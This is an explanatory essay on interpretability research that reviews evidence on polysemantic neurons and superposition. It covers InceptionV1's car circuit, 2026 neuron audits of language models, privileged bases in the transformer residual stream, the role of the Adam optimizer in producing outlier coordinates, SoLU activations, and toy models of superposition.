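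Artificial images are particularly useful because they can contain only the suspected property. If a unit thought to detect vertical rails responds to plain drawings of rails, that interpretation is probably right. If it responds to a cradle whose rails are covered, the interpretation is at best incomplete. Incoming weights can also help show whether a neuron's triggers share a property. A neuron that detects a shared property should get most of its input from detectors of that property, whereas a neuron with unrelated triggers should get input from a separate source for each.

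A neuron can draw on separate sources without being polysemantic. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to a dog's head whether it faces left or right. The network detects the two cases in separate pathways, which inhibit each other, and then combines them. Olah and colleagues call such neurons multifaceted, a broader term that also covers polysemantic ones. One might expect much the same wiring in a neuron that detects cats and cars, but the dog neuron differs in that people have a single name for both of its triggers.

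Even 4e:55 is now in dispute. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars. If so, it should respond to a plain V, and respond less to a cat or car whose V is hidden. The proposal also has to account for the whiskers and furry legs in the optimised images, which the program added to make the neuron fire more strongly. The neuron might respond to both V shapes and whiskers, in which case both descriptions would be partly right.

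### Single neurons in 2026

Researchers found the same pattern in language models. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which neurons in a small language model seemed to fire on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each. Two sets of findings published in 2026 suggest that neurons are much easier to interpret than that study implies, although they define the question differently.

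Cammarata's main estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. It counts neuron poles, meaning either the positive or the negative activations of one neuron. About 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. By contrast, a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

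Counting poles instead of neurons can change the measured rate of polysemanticity. If a neuron's positive activations represent one thing and its negative activations represent something unrelated, each pole has one meaning but the neuron has two. In principle, 90% of poles could have one meaning while most neurons had two. But InceptionV1's ReLU neurons have no negative activations, so a pole is probably the fairer equivalent of one of them.

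The estimate also depends on what counts as related. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would probably call them unrelated. Cammarata argues that most apparent polysemanticity arises through this kind of growth, which makes it less arbitrary than it looks. This is plausible, but a long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things.

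Weak activations complicate the analysis here, as they did in the vision networks. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responded weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its other activations looked unrelated to ships because the tool examined only the preceding text, but in many of these cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata says that the exact percentage depends on the threshold chosen for weak activations and should be treated only as a rough guide.

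The loss from ignoring weak activations varies between models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the most active neurons for each word fragment and set the rest to zero. Their model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sends each fragment to a few groups of neurons called experts. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or about 8%, raised prediction error by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same increase in error. The Gemma 3 models, which do not use experts, needed between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons. Larger models needed a smaller share, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. An account of only the strongest activations leaves out more of what such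 models use.

Cammarata also returned to InceptionV1, where almost none of the last-layer neurons had been easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, and found 99–100% of its last-layer neurons easy to interpret. This is again a human judgement, but such a large change suggests that at least some of the difficulty came from the original network's design.

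In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined a neuron's effects instead of its triggers. They explain that each neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the running vector that passes through the model. Whatever made the neuron fire, it can add only more or less of that vector, or of its opposite if the activation is negative. The researchers interpreted these contributions with a tool called the J-lens, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

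One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, fires when the model recalls the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it recalls the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce the word "John". An automatic description of the neuron's triggers did not mention John. The shared word explains the neuron's role well, although this explanation treats the name as one concept when the two Johns could equally count as two.

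These findings are compatible with the older observation that neurons can fire on unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap accept that observation, and their figure of about 1% concerns unrelated concepts in what a neuron adds at one moment. Cammarata disputes how often the triggers are unrelated, but a pole with one main function could still count as polysemantic by Mu and Andreas's standard, which required only some unrelated concepts. The findings count against the view that neurons in current language models are mostly arbitrary mixtures. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University is unconvinced and regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch.

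*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some support, reporting that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. But counting interpretable neurons does not settle whether a network has more features than dimensions, because even if every neuron mainly represented one feature, combinations of neurons could represent additional ones.

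## The car circuit and the first statement of the hypothesis

The images that activate a neuron don't show how the network computes the neuron's response. In *Zoom In*, published in March 2020, Olah and colleagues looked for this in the weights between neurons. In one example, a neuron that detected cars passed its signal to a group of neurons that seemed to detect dogs. *Zoom In* called this superposition and proposed it as the reason polysemantic neurons exist.

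### Reading the weights

Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a "computational subgraph" of a network, meaning a set of its features and the weights that connect them. A feature in a circuit can be a single neuron or a direction that combines several. The weight between two directions is a weighted sum of the weights between their neurons. Suppose one neuron excites three neurons in the next layer with a weight of 0.5 each. The unit-length direction that combines those three equally is (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), so the weight from the neuron to that direction is 3 × 0.5 × 0.58, or about 0.87.

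InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image. The connection between two neurons is therefore often a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. For example, a simple curve detector in an early layer excites a more sophisticated one in a later layer through a five-by-five grid. The positive weights form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them, so the later neuron responds when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the later neuron at every point along the curve.

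Olah and colleagues argue that claims like this are easy to falsify, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changing its weights will do. *Curve Circuits* (2021), a later article in the same Circuits thread, reports a demanding test in which the researchers built a small network by hand, using the algorithm they had found in InceptionV1's weights. Its curve detectors responded much like InceptionV1's across a range of radii and orientations.

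### A car among the dogs

Cammarata and Olah found the car circuit in 2019. It starts with a car neuron in mixed4c, a layer somewhat past the middle of InceptionV1, that detects windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car feature spreads over a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than going to another neuron just for cars.

The network had a neuron for cars alone before it mixed that neuron's signal with other features. Olah and colleagues inferred from this that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", rather than a result that was difficult to avoid because the computations that detect cars and dogs were closely intertwined.

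*Zoom In* explains the mixing as a way to save neurons for more important tasks. InceptionV1 has to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog, so it has many neurons for dogs. If cars and dogs rarely appear together, the same neurons can also carry information about cars with little interference. A footnote adds that this is geometrically possible because high-dimensional spaces contain exponentially many almost orthogonal vectors. In this essay, superposition means that a circuit spreads a feature over many neurons, presumably to fit more features into a limited number of them. By 2022, superposition was instead defined as representing more features than there are dimensions.

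This could save a neuron. Suppose that three neurons each detect a different kind of dog with an activation of 1, and that a car raises all three to 0.5. A later neuron can detect the car by adding the three activations and subtracting 1.2. A car gives 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, while one kind of dog gives 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which the ReLU turns into zero. Other later neurons can detect each kind of dog by subtracting 0.5 from a single activation. Three neurons thus represent four features. But an image that fully activates two of the dog neurons gives 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, a false signal for a car. This could easily happen in InceptionV1, where one dog presumably activates many neurons.

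The three-neuron code is also far from orthogonal. If a feature uses *m* neurons equally, its direction has a cosine similarity of 1/√*m* with each of those neurons' axes. This is 0.58 for three neurons and falls to 0.1 only at 100. So the footnote fits the car example only if the car feature is spread over many neurons, or if the dog features are spread out too.

A photograph that contains both a car and a dog may still meet the condition that the two must not occur together, because a convolutional network computes each neuron's activation separately at many positions. A car on the left and a dog on the right may hardly interfere.

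### What the weights show

The images that most activate each neuron could have revealed that some neurons respond to both dogs and cars, but not where the response to cars came from. That response might have come from an outline that cars and dogs share, like the round shape that Nguyen and colleagues could not rule out for their turtles and divers. The weights show that at least part of it comes through a neuron that already detects cars. They also show that the same signal goes to several neurons, which makes the pattern harder to dismiss as a quirk of one neuron.

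But a weight connects two neurons, and its meaning depends on what both detect. The case for superposition requires the later neurons to be dog detectors, and the evidence for that was weaker. Olah and colleagues said only that the neurons seemed to be detecting dogs, and *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* calls them "putative dog detectors".

The published weights are also a simplification. Many of the neurons in the essay receive their input through a bottleneck, a smaller set of units with its own ReLU. Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights into the bottleneck by the weights out of it and ignored this ReLU. If a neuron has a weight of −1 to a bottleneck unit, and that unit has a weight of −1 to a later neuron, the product is +1, which looks like excitation. But if the bottleneck unit is already off, inhibiting it further changes nothing. A published weight therefore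 shows a possible influence, and measuring its size requires running the network on real images.

### Retrieving the car

The saving also depends on what later layers can recover. Olah and colleagues wrote that the network can accurately retrieve the dog feature as long as cars and dogs do not occur together. If so, the car signal would do no harm, but spreading it across the dog neurons would save a neuron only if later layers could also identify the car. They reported no test of either condition. One could look for later neurons that combine the supposed dog neurons in the pattern that would represent a car, then cut the connections from the car neuron and see whether those later neurons stop responding to cars.

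Cammarata now considers the original interpretation a mistake. In the 2026 essay, Cammarata recalls that they thought the pattern hid the car in a high-dimensional space, from which later neurons would read it back out, "but nothing reads that combination". If that is right, the circuit does not store a hidden car feature.

Even without this finding, the weights had other possible explanations. Training may have left some stray connections in place because they do little harm, for instance if cars rarely appear with dogs and later layers have other evidence about cars. Mu and Andreas's example of clean rooms and igloos seems to have been such an accident. Removing the connections should make the network noticeably less accurate only if they are useful.

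The next layer might also use a rotated code, in which features are spread over several neurons but do not outnumber them, as in the two-unit network for clothing and plurals. Finding one feature spread over several neurons does not rule this out. Researchers would need to count the features or show that they interfere in ways that orthogonal features would not.

### Facing the camera

The supposed dog neurons might instead detect something that cars and dogs have in common, the explanation Cammarata now prefers. The journalist 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace signals through the circuit and cut connections, and concluded that the neurons detect symmetrical objects that directly face the camera. The car signal picks up this information about pose and then continues to the separate circuits that classify cars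 and dogs.

The neurons had looked like dog detectors because the training images contained far more dogs than cars. A program that adjusts an image to excite a neuron can get stuck on dogs, even if other symmetrical objects would also excite it. A similar explanation has been given for the whiskers in the images optimised for neuron 4e:55.

The new interpretation explains why these neurons in particular receive the car signal. However, the car neuron may also respond to cars seen from the side, since they too have windows above and wheels below. If the later neurons detect pose, other inputs must weaken their response to side views. The later neurons should also respond to symmetrical objects that are neither cars nor dogs, and respond less to a dog that has turned its head.

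The neurons' combined activity should distinguish a car from other symmetrical objects that face the camera if the neurons store a hidden car feature, but not if they detect only pose. Tracing the signal to the car-classifying circuit does not decide between these two interpretations, because both allow the signal to get there.

Cammarata's team has used predictions of this kind to check its descriptions of neurons in language models. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) describes a test on 200 randomly chosen neurons, in which AI agents used the descriptions to write new texts. Among the cases the team could evaluate, 76% of the texts meant to activate a neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of similar texts meant not to activate it. The same method could test the description of the supposed dog neurons, using images instead of texts. DeepTech深科技 also points out that superposition has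 other theoretical and experimental support, so reinterpreting its original example does not refute it.

### Looking for a second example

Olah and colleagues listed superposition as a circuit motif, a pattern that recurs in different circuits, but gave only one example. Cammarata never saw another and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

Much of the later work in the Circuits thread concerned neurons that were easier to interpret. A survey of the first five layers covered 1,056 neurons but did not include the layers in the car circuit. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) analyses neurons that respond where fine detail meets a smoother area, as at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Studies like this one and *Curve Circuits* are good evidence that weights can be meaningful, but they don't explain why a network would use the same neurons for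 cars and dogs.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), by Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, studied CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. One of its neurons responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider", which look nothing alike but are related in meaning. Cammarata says that a subsection of this paper contained the first version of recursive generalization, the idea that a neuron gradually comes to respond to related things, as the "iy" neuron did.

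This idea and superposition make different predictions about training. In an illustration from 高, a neuron first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then also to other yellow things, round objects and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to green broccoli. If neurons develop this way, researchers who follow one through training should see the intermediate steps. Superposition doesn't require these steps, because unrelated features can share a neuron if they rarely occur together.

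Cammarata also tested whether a shortage of neurons makes a network combine unrelated features. According to 高, Cammarata reduced layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Information cannot bypass this layer. All ten neurons were still easy to interpret, but they had broader functions. One responded to curves and loops in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others covered several kinds of circle.

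This result supports recursive generalization, but it is a weak test of superposition. Superposition should help with features that are rarely active, but most photographs contain curves at many angles. Ten dimensions also allow few almost orthogonal directions, since two random directions typically overlap by about 0.32, compared with 0.05 in 480 dimensions. A smaller reduction in a later layer, where features such as cars are rarer, would be more informative.

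### Unfolding a network

Olah and colleagues hoped to deal with polysemantic neurons either by training networks without them or by "unfolding" existing networks. Unfolding would turn polysemantic neurons into pure features that each respond to one thing. In the example with three dog neurons, the unfolded layer would have four units, one for each kind of dog and one for cars. The earlier car neuron would have a single weight to the new car unit instead of three weights to the dog neurons, and a researcher could then interpret each weight separately.

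Doing this requires knowing the four directions in advance. Researchers later used sparse autoencoders to look for such directions, including in InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that some neurons nobody had been able to interpret help represent interpretable features, including curve detectors missing from the known family of neurons. A curve detector without its own neuron is a promising example of a feature spread across several neurons, and it is easier to check than most because researchers can test it with artificial curves. Like the car feature, though, it could also belong to a rotated code.

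*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies k-sparse autoencoders to layers mixed4a to mixed4e, which include the car circuit. It describes a progression from animal parts in particular positions to general animal parts and then to specific animals. It says that superposition seems prevalent in these layers, but treats it as a difficulty for the analysis rather than a claim to test.

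If Cammarata is right, there is little to unfold. 高 reports that features from sparse autoencoders responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, which suggests that the method can make a network harder to interpret. But one would also expect this result if the network had more features than neurons and this particular method of unfolding had failed to find them.

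## Privileged bases and transformer language models

Researchers disagree about how many of InceptionV1's neurons are polysemantic, but they agree that it makes sense to ask what a neuron detects. In a transformer, asking what a single coordinate detects makes sense for some activation vectors but not for others. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) distinguished the two cases by whether someone could rotate a vector's coordinates without changing what the model does.

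### The residual stream

A transformer turns each token (a word or word fragment) into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP layers contain the neurons. Each layer multiplies the vector by a matrix to get its input, computes a result, multiplies that result by another matrix, and adds the product to the vector. The vector is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream.

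The residual stream does no processing of its own, which is unusual. ResNets, the most similar networks in wide use, apply nonlinear functions to their running total or whenever a layer reads it. In a transformer, layers read from and write to the stream linearly, apart from a normalisation step discussed below.

The two-unit network that read "shirts" can serve as a small example of a stream. Suppose the original vector is (1.2, 1.6), which represents clothing, and a layer adds (−0.8, 0.6), which represents the plural. The stream is then (0.4, 2.2), and a later neuron that reads it with weights (1, 1) receives 0.4 + 2.2 = 2.6.

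Let *M* be the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which rotates the plane by about 53 degrees. We multiply everything that enters the stream by *M*, and the weights that read from the stream by the inverse, *M*⁻¹.

| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector | (1.2, 1.6) | (2, 0) |
| Added by a layer | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Residual stream | (0.4, 2.2) | (2, 1) |
| Reading weights | (1, 1) | (1.4, −0.2) |
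| Neuron's input | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The neuron receives the same input as before, because 1.4 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. In general, if *W* is the reading matrix and *x* is the stream, then (*WM*⁻¹)(*Mx*) = *Wx*. This holds for every input and every invertible matrix *M*, so the two models give the same output.

The coordinates of the original stream look polysemantic, while each coordinate of the rotated stream has a single meaning. The models compute the same function, so the meaning of a single coordinate depends on an arbitrary choice among equivalent models.

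### How a ReLU makes the axes special

A ReLU on each coordinate breaks this symmetry. For example, it turns the plural vector on its own, (−0.8, 0.6), into (0, 0.6). But if the rotation comes first, the vector becomes (0, 1), the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and *M*⁻¹ turns it back into (−0.8, 0.6). No choice of later weights can make the two results agree for every input. Some changes still preserve the network's output, such as swapping two neurons, or doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones, but these don't mix neurons together.

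Elhage and colleagues say that a vector has a privileged basis when something about the architecture encourages features to line up with its coordinates. In a transformer, the tokens, the MLP activations and the attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on each earlier one, have a privileged basis. The residual stream and the smaller vectors that attention layers compute from it do not. Word embeddings also lack one, so Arora and colleagues had to search for the directions they called atoms.

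*Toy Models of Superposition* describes a privileged basis as a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable, but having one does not guarantee that features will align with neurons.

Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) raises a possible objection to the rotation argument. Each time a layer reads the stream, LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Elhage and colleagues answer that subtracting the average is a fixed linear operation, so it can be merged into the next matrix along with the learned weights. The remaining division only rescales the whole vector, so it does not favour any axis.

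### A hundred neurons per dimension

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) mostly avoids interpreting the residual stream. It studies small transformers with only attention layers and multiplies their weight matrices together to show how one layer affects another, without interpreting the vectors in between. The nonlinear function in an MLP layer prevents the matrices on either side of it from being multiplied together in this way, so researchers have to work out what the neurons represent.

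Elhage and colleagues had reasons to expect MLP neurons to be easy to interpret. The activation function should encourage features to align with individual neurons. An MLP layer also typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and information can bypass these neurons. But most were hard to interpret. The exceptions were about 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. Because MLP layers contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, most of the model remained unexplained.

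The paper's argument for superposition concerns the residual stream. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream has passed 25 MLP layers, each with four neurons per stream dimension. There are therefore 100 neurons per dimension before this point and 100 after it. The earlier neurons can influence the later ones only through the stream, "somehow communicating in superposition", in the paper's words. The paper calls the stream a bottleneck and says that vectors in such a bottleneck are likely to be unusually hard to interpret.

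If the residual stream has 1,000 dimensions, 100,000 neurons would have written to it by halfway through the model. Each neuron writes along its own fixed direction, and these directions cannot all be orthogonal. This does not prove that the stream carries more than 1,000 features, because many neurons might write similar information and later layers might not need all of it. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads delete information by reading it and writing back its negative, which would free space for later layers. The count therefore shows that a large model would benefit greatly from superposition in the stream, but other evidence is needed to measure how much superposition it uses.

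### An activation function that favours single neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to reduce superposition in the MLP layers by changing the architecture. Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU, which multiplies each number *x* by a value between 0 and 1 that depends only on *x*. The new function, SoLU, makes this multiplier depend on the other neurons too:

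SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*).

The softmax raises *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The resulting multipliers add up to 1, and if one number is much larger than the others, its multiplier makes up most of that total.

SoLU turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (1.9, 0, 1.9, 0), so the strong neurons suppress the weak ones. It also weakens a feature more if the feature is spread over several neurons. A feature of length 4 with its own neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), which is almost unchanged. A feature of the same length spread evenly over four neurons, (2, 2, 2, 2), becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has a length of only 1.

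SoLU alone made models perform worse, as would be expected if models benefit from spreading features over shared neurons. They performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. When the researchers added an extra LayerNorm after SoLU, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size. Results on particular tasks were also similar overall, though these SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions.

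To test whether the neurons had become easier to interpret, the researchers rated 60 neurons from each model by hand, without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they looked at about 20 passages that strongly activated it and took one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

| Model | Ordinary | SoLU with LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
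| 1 to 40 layers (four models of each type) | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The gain in the smaller models is too large and consistent to be chance, but the nine-point gain in the largest model could easily be, since it comes from comparing only two samples of 60. Elhage and colleagues suggest that large models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take more than two minutes to recognise.

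A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but an ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the other two types. SoLU may therefore account for only part of the difference, although 60 neurons are too few to estimate how much.

The researchers also found kinds of neurons they had rarely been able to identify before, especially in early layers. Three neurons responded to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, but not in English. A neuron near the end of one model responded to the token "st" and made "rag" more likely to follow, as in "stragglers". In a one-layer model, a neuron responded to text in base64, which encodes data as strings of letters and digits. Neurons in a one-layer model affect only the next-token prediction, so the researchers could read this neuron's effect from the weights. They found that it raised the probability of more base64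 text.

### Features in the small activations

The extra LayerNorm restored performance, but Elhage and colleagues came to suspect that it did so by making superposition possible again. LayerNorm removes differences in overall size. SoLU turns (4, 4, 0, 0) into about (2, 2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). Before applying its learned weights, LayerNorm turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1). A pattern that SoLU has made very faint can therefore affect later layers as much as a strong one, if no strong pattern is present at the same time.

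This suggests two tiers of features. Features in the first tier have their own neurons and dominate whenever they are present. Features in the second tier are spread over many neurons and produce only small activations before the LayerNorm, but they have a large effect when no first-tier feature is active. Someone who looked only at each neuron's strongest activations would miss the second tier.

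To look for hidden features, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. Some examples used activations from before the LayerNorm and others from after it. Weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after the LayerNorm than before it. This is consistent with hidden features, but the researcher knew which group each example came from, and the test covered only one neuron.

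The LayerNorm also complicates the ratings. The softmax divides all of a token's activations by the same number, and the LayerNorm cancels that division. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model with the activation function *xeˣ* would therefore behave identically. The division affects only the activations before the LayerNorm, which are the ones the raters saw. It makes a neuron look less active when other neurons are strongly active, so it could rank confusing passages lower in a neuron's list without changing the model's behaviour. But the exponential does affect behaviour, because it exaggerates the difference between strong and weak activations.

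The researchers later became more pessimistic about their ratings. Strong activations turned out to be a poor guide to whether a neuron has a single meaning overall, at least in a model designed to make strong activations clean.

Elhage and colleagues nevertheless regard the changes in performance as "the first real (albeit circumstantial) evidence" for preferring superposition to other explanations of polysemantic neurons. As the hypothesis predicts, performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered once those features could affect later layers again. But performance alone cannot confirm this explanation, because SoLU also shrinks many activations, which could make a network harder to train for reasons unrelated to superposition. The researchers had originally added the LayerNorm to fix just such a problem.

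### Special axes in the residual stream

Researchers can test the rotation argument. If the stream's axes are arbitrary, a large feature should be spread over many coordinates, each with about 1/√*d* of its size, or less than 3% in 1,280 dimensions. But Tim Dettmers had found that a few coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found similar outliers in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values, greater than 6 in absolute value.

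They also used kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme values dominate a set of numbers. The coordinates of a random direction in a large space, or of a sum of such directions, look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. Replacing one of 1,280 normally distributed coordinates with a value 20 times the standard deviation raises the kurtosis to about 74. The kurtosis of the model's stream was far above 3. It fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers applied a random rotation to the same vectors, so the extreme values depended on the axes the model used.

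They tested several possible causes of the outliers. The learned weights in LayerNorm treat coordinates separately, so they trained a model with a version of normalisation that works the same way in any rotated coordinates, but the outliers remained. Rounding error was another possible cause, because computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes. But rotating a trained model changed its accuracy by less than the usual variation between training runs.

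The most informative experiments used fixed random rotations during training. In one model, every layer read from and wrote to the residual stream through the same rotation. The stream's kurtosis fell to about 3, but the outliers reappeared in the rotated vectors that the layers received. In another model, each read and write used its own rotation, and only slight traces of the outliers remained. The special axes seem to come from the coordinates in which the layers store their weights, and large outliers seem to require many layers to share those coordinates. Both models performed as well as the original, so the outliers were apparently a side effect of training and not necessary for performance.

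### The optimizer as a cause

This left the optimizer, which adjusts the weights during training. Most transformers use Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. Suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 4. Plain gradient descent changes them in the ratio 3 to 4, but Adam's first step changes both by about the same amount, so it points along (1, 1). Rotating the coordinates with the same matrix *M* as before turns the gradient into (5, 0). Adam's step then points along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, unlike that of gradient descent.

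Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, attributes Adam's dependence on the basis to its squaring of each gradient component separately, which does not commute with rotation. Singh trained copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function and differed only by rotations inside the attention heads. The copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the matrices that determine where the heads attend differed by 56%. The experiment did not rotate the residual stream, but it shows that an arbitrary choice of coordinates can change the model that Adam produces.

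Elhage and colleagues suspected that the Adam optimizer caused the privileged basis but said they could not conclusively show it. Caples and Neuhaus tested this in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed around zero with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy.

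This is strong evidence that Adam matters, but SGD differs from Adam in other ways too. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the coordinates in *From Attention to Activation* by using OrthoAdam, a version of Adam that computes its averages in randomly rotated coordinates. The table shows results for a model with 130 million parameters. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

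| Optimizer | Other settings | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | modified softmax, one scale for all coordinates | 140 | 26.6 |
| SGD with momentum, eight times longer | the same | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| OrthoAdam | the same | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm, with a scale for each coordinate | 188 | 26.6 |
| OrthoAdam | ordinary softmax | 323 | 27.3 |

The first and third rows show that rotating Adam's coordinates can remove the outliers with almost no downside. The last two rows show that the optimizer is not the only cause. The LayerNorm result is expected, because a separate scale for each coordinate also makes the axes special. The softmax result is more puzzling, because attention scores do not change when the stream and its weights rotate together, so the softmax should not favour any axis. An ordinary softmax, unlike the modified version, forces each attention head to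 attend to something even when nothing is relevant. In longer runs with the ordinary softmax, the extreme values that remained under OrthoAdam were mostly in the vector of the first token, which heads attend to when nothing else is relevant.

Normalisation also affects how large the outliers become. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) compared a standard transformer with one without the usual normalisation layers. They measured outliers with a form of kurtosis that equals 1 when all coordinates are equally active. With Adam, it averaged 61 in the standard design and 12 in the new one. With SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in rotated coordinates, it averaged 5.1 and 1.2. These results are consistent with the 2023 finding about LayerNorm, since normalisation without separate weights cannot select particular axes but may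 still let outliers grow once the optimizer has selected some.

It is less clear whether transformers benefit from training in their usual coordinates. The models with rotated streams and OrthoAdam did about as well as ordinary ones. However, *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that transformers trained worse with Adam when the researchers rotated the parameters within each layer. ResNet-50, an image network, trained about equally well with or without the rotation.

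The rotation argument is still correct about what a trained model computes, but it cannot be used to predict which of many equivalent models training will produce. The outliers give researchers a reason to examine a few dozen coordinates of the stream, although Kaul and colleagues suspect that these coordinates do not correspond to any meaningful feature of the text, because they are extreme whatever the input. The outliers are also not evidence against superposition, because rotating the stream can remove them completely without changing the number of features or the angles between their directions.

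## The toy-model experiments of 2022

*Toy Models of Superposition*, published in September 2022, defines superposition as having more features than dimensions, a definition that can apply to any layer, with or without neurons. In 2020, Olah and colleagues had used the word to mean spreading a feature over many neurons.

The two definitions classify the network that read "shirts" differently, because it spreads each feature over both units but has no more features than dimensions. They also classify word embeddings differently, because these have no neurons but can have more features than dimensions.

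Elhage and colleagues also define superposition using a matrix. If the columns of *W* are the directions of the represented features, then *W*ᵀ*W* contains the dot product of every pair of directions, and the features are in superposition if this matrix has no inverse. For the red, green and blue directions that point to the corners of a triangle, the rows of *W*ᵀ*W* are (1, −0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 1, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5, 1). Each row adds up to zero, so the matrix has no inverse, which is why that code represented white and black identically.

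Applying this definition to a real network requires a list of its features, which nobody has. Elhage and colleagues instead invented the features and trained small networks to represent them. They knew of no earlier work that had unambiguously demonstrated this kind of superposition in a neural network.

### A network with known features

The input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, and each number is a feature. A feature is usually zero, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The network compresses the list into *m* numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

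*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*).

Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature in the *m*-dimensional space, and multiplying a vector in that space by *W*ᵀ gives its dot product with each direction. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* explains why it is reasonable to decode with *W*ᵀ instead of a second, independent matrix. If the directions were orthogonal and of length 1, *W*ᵀ would recover the features exactly, so it should come close if they are nearly orthogonal. The bias *b* filters out small amounts of interference and can also supply the average value of a feature that the network does not represent.

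Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance *I* of each feature:

Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′)².

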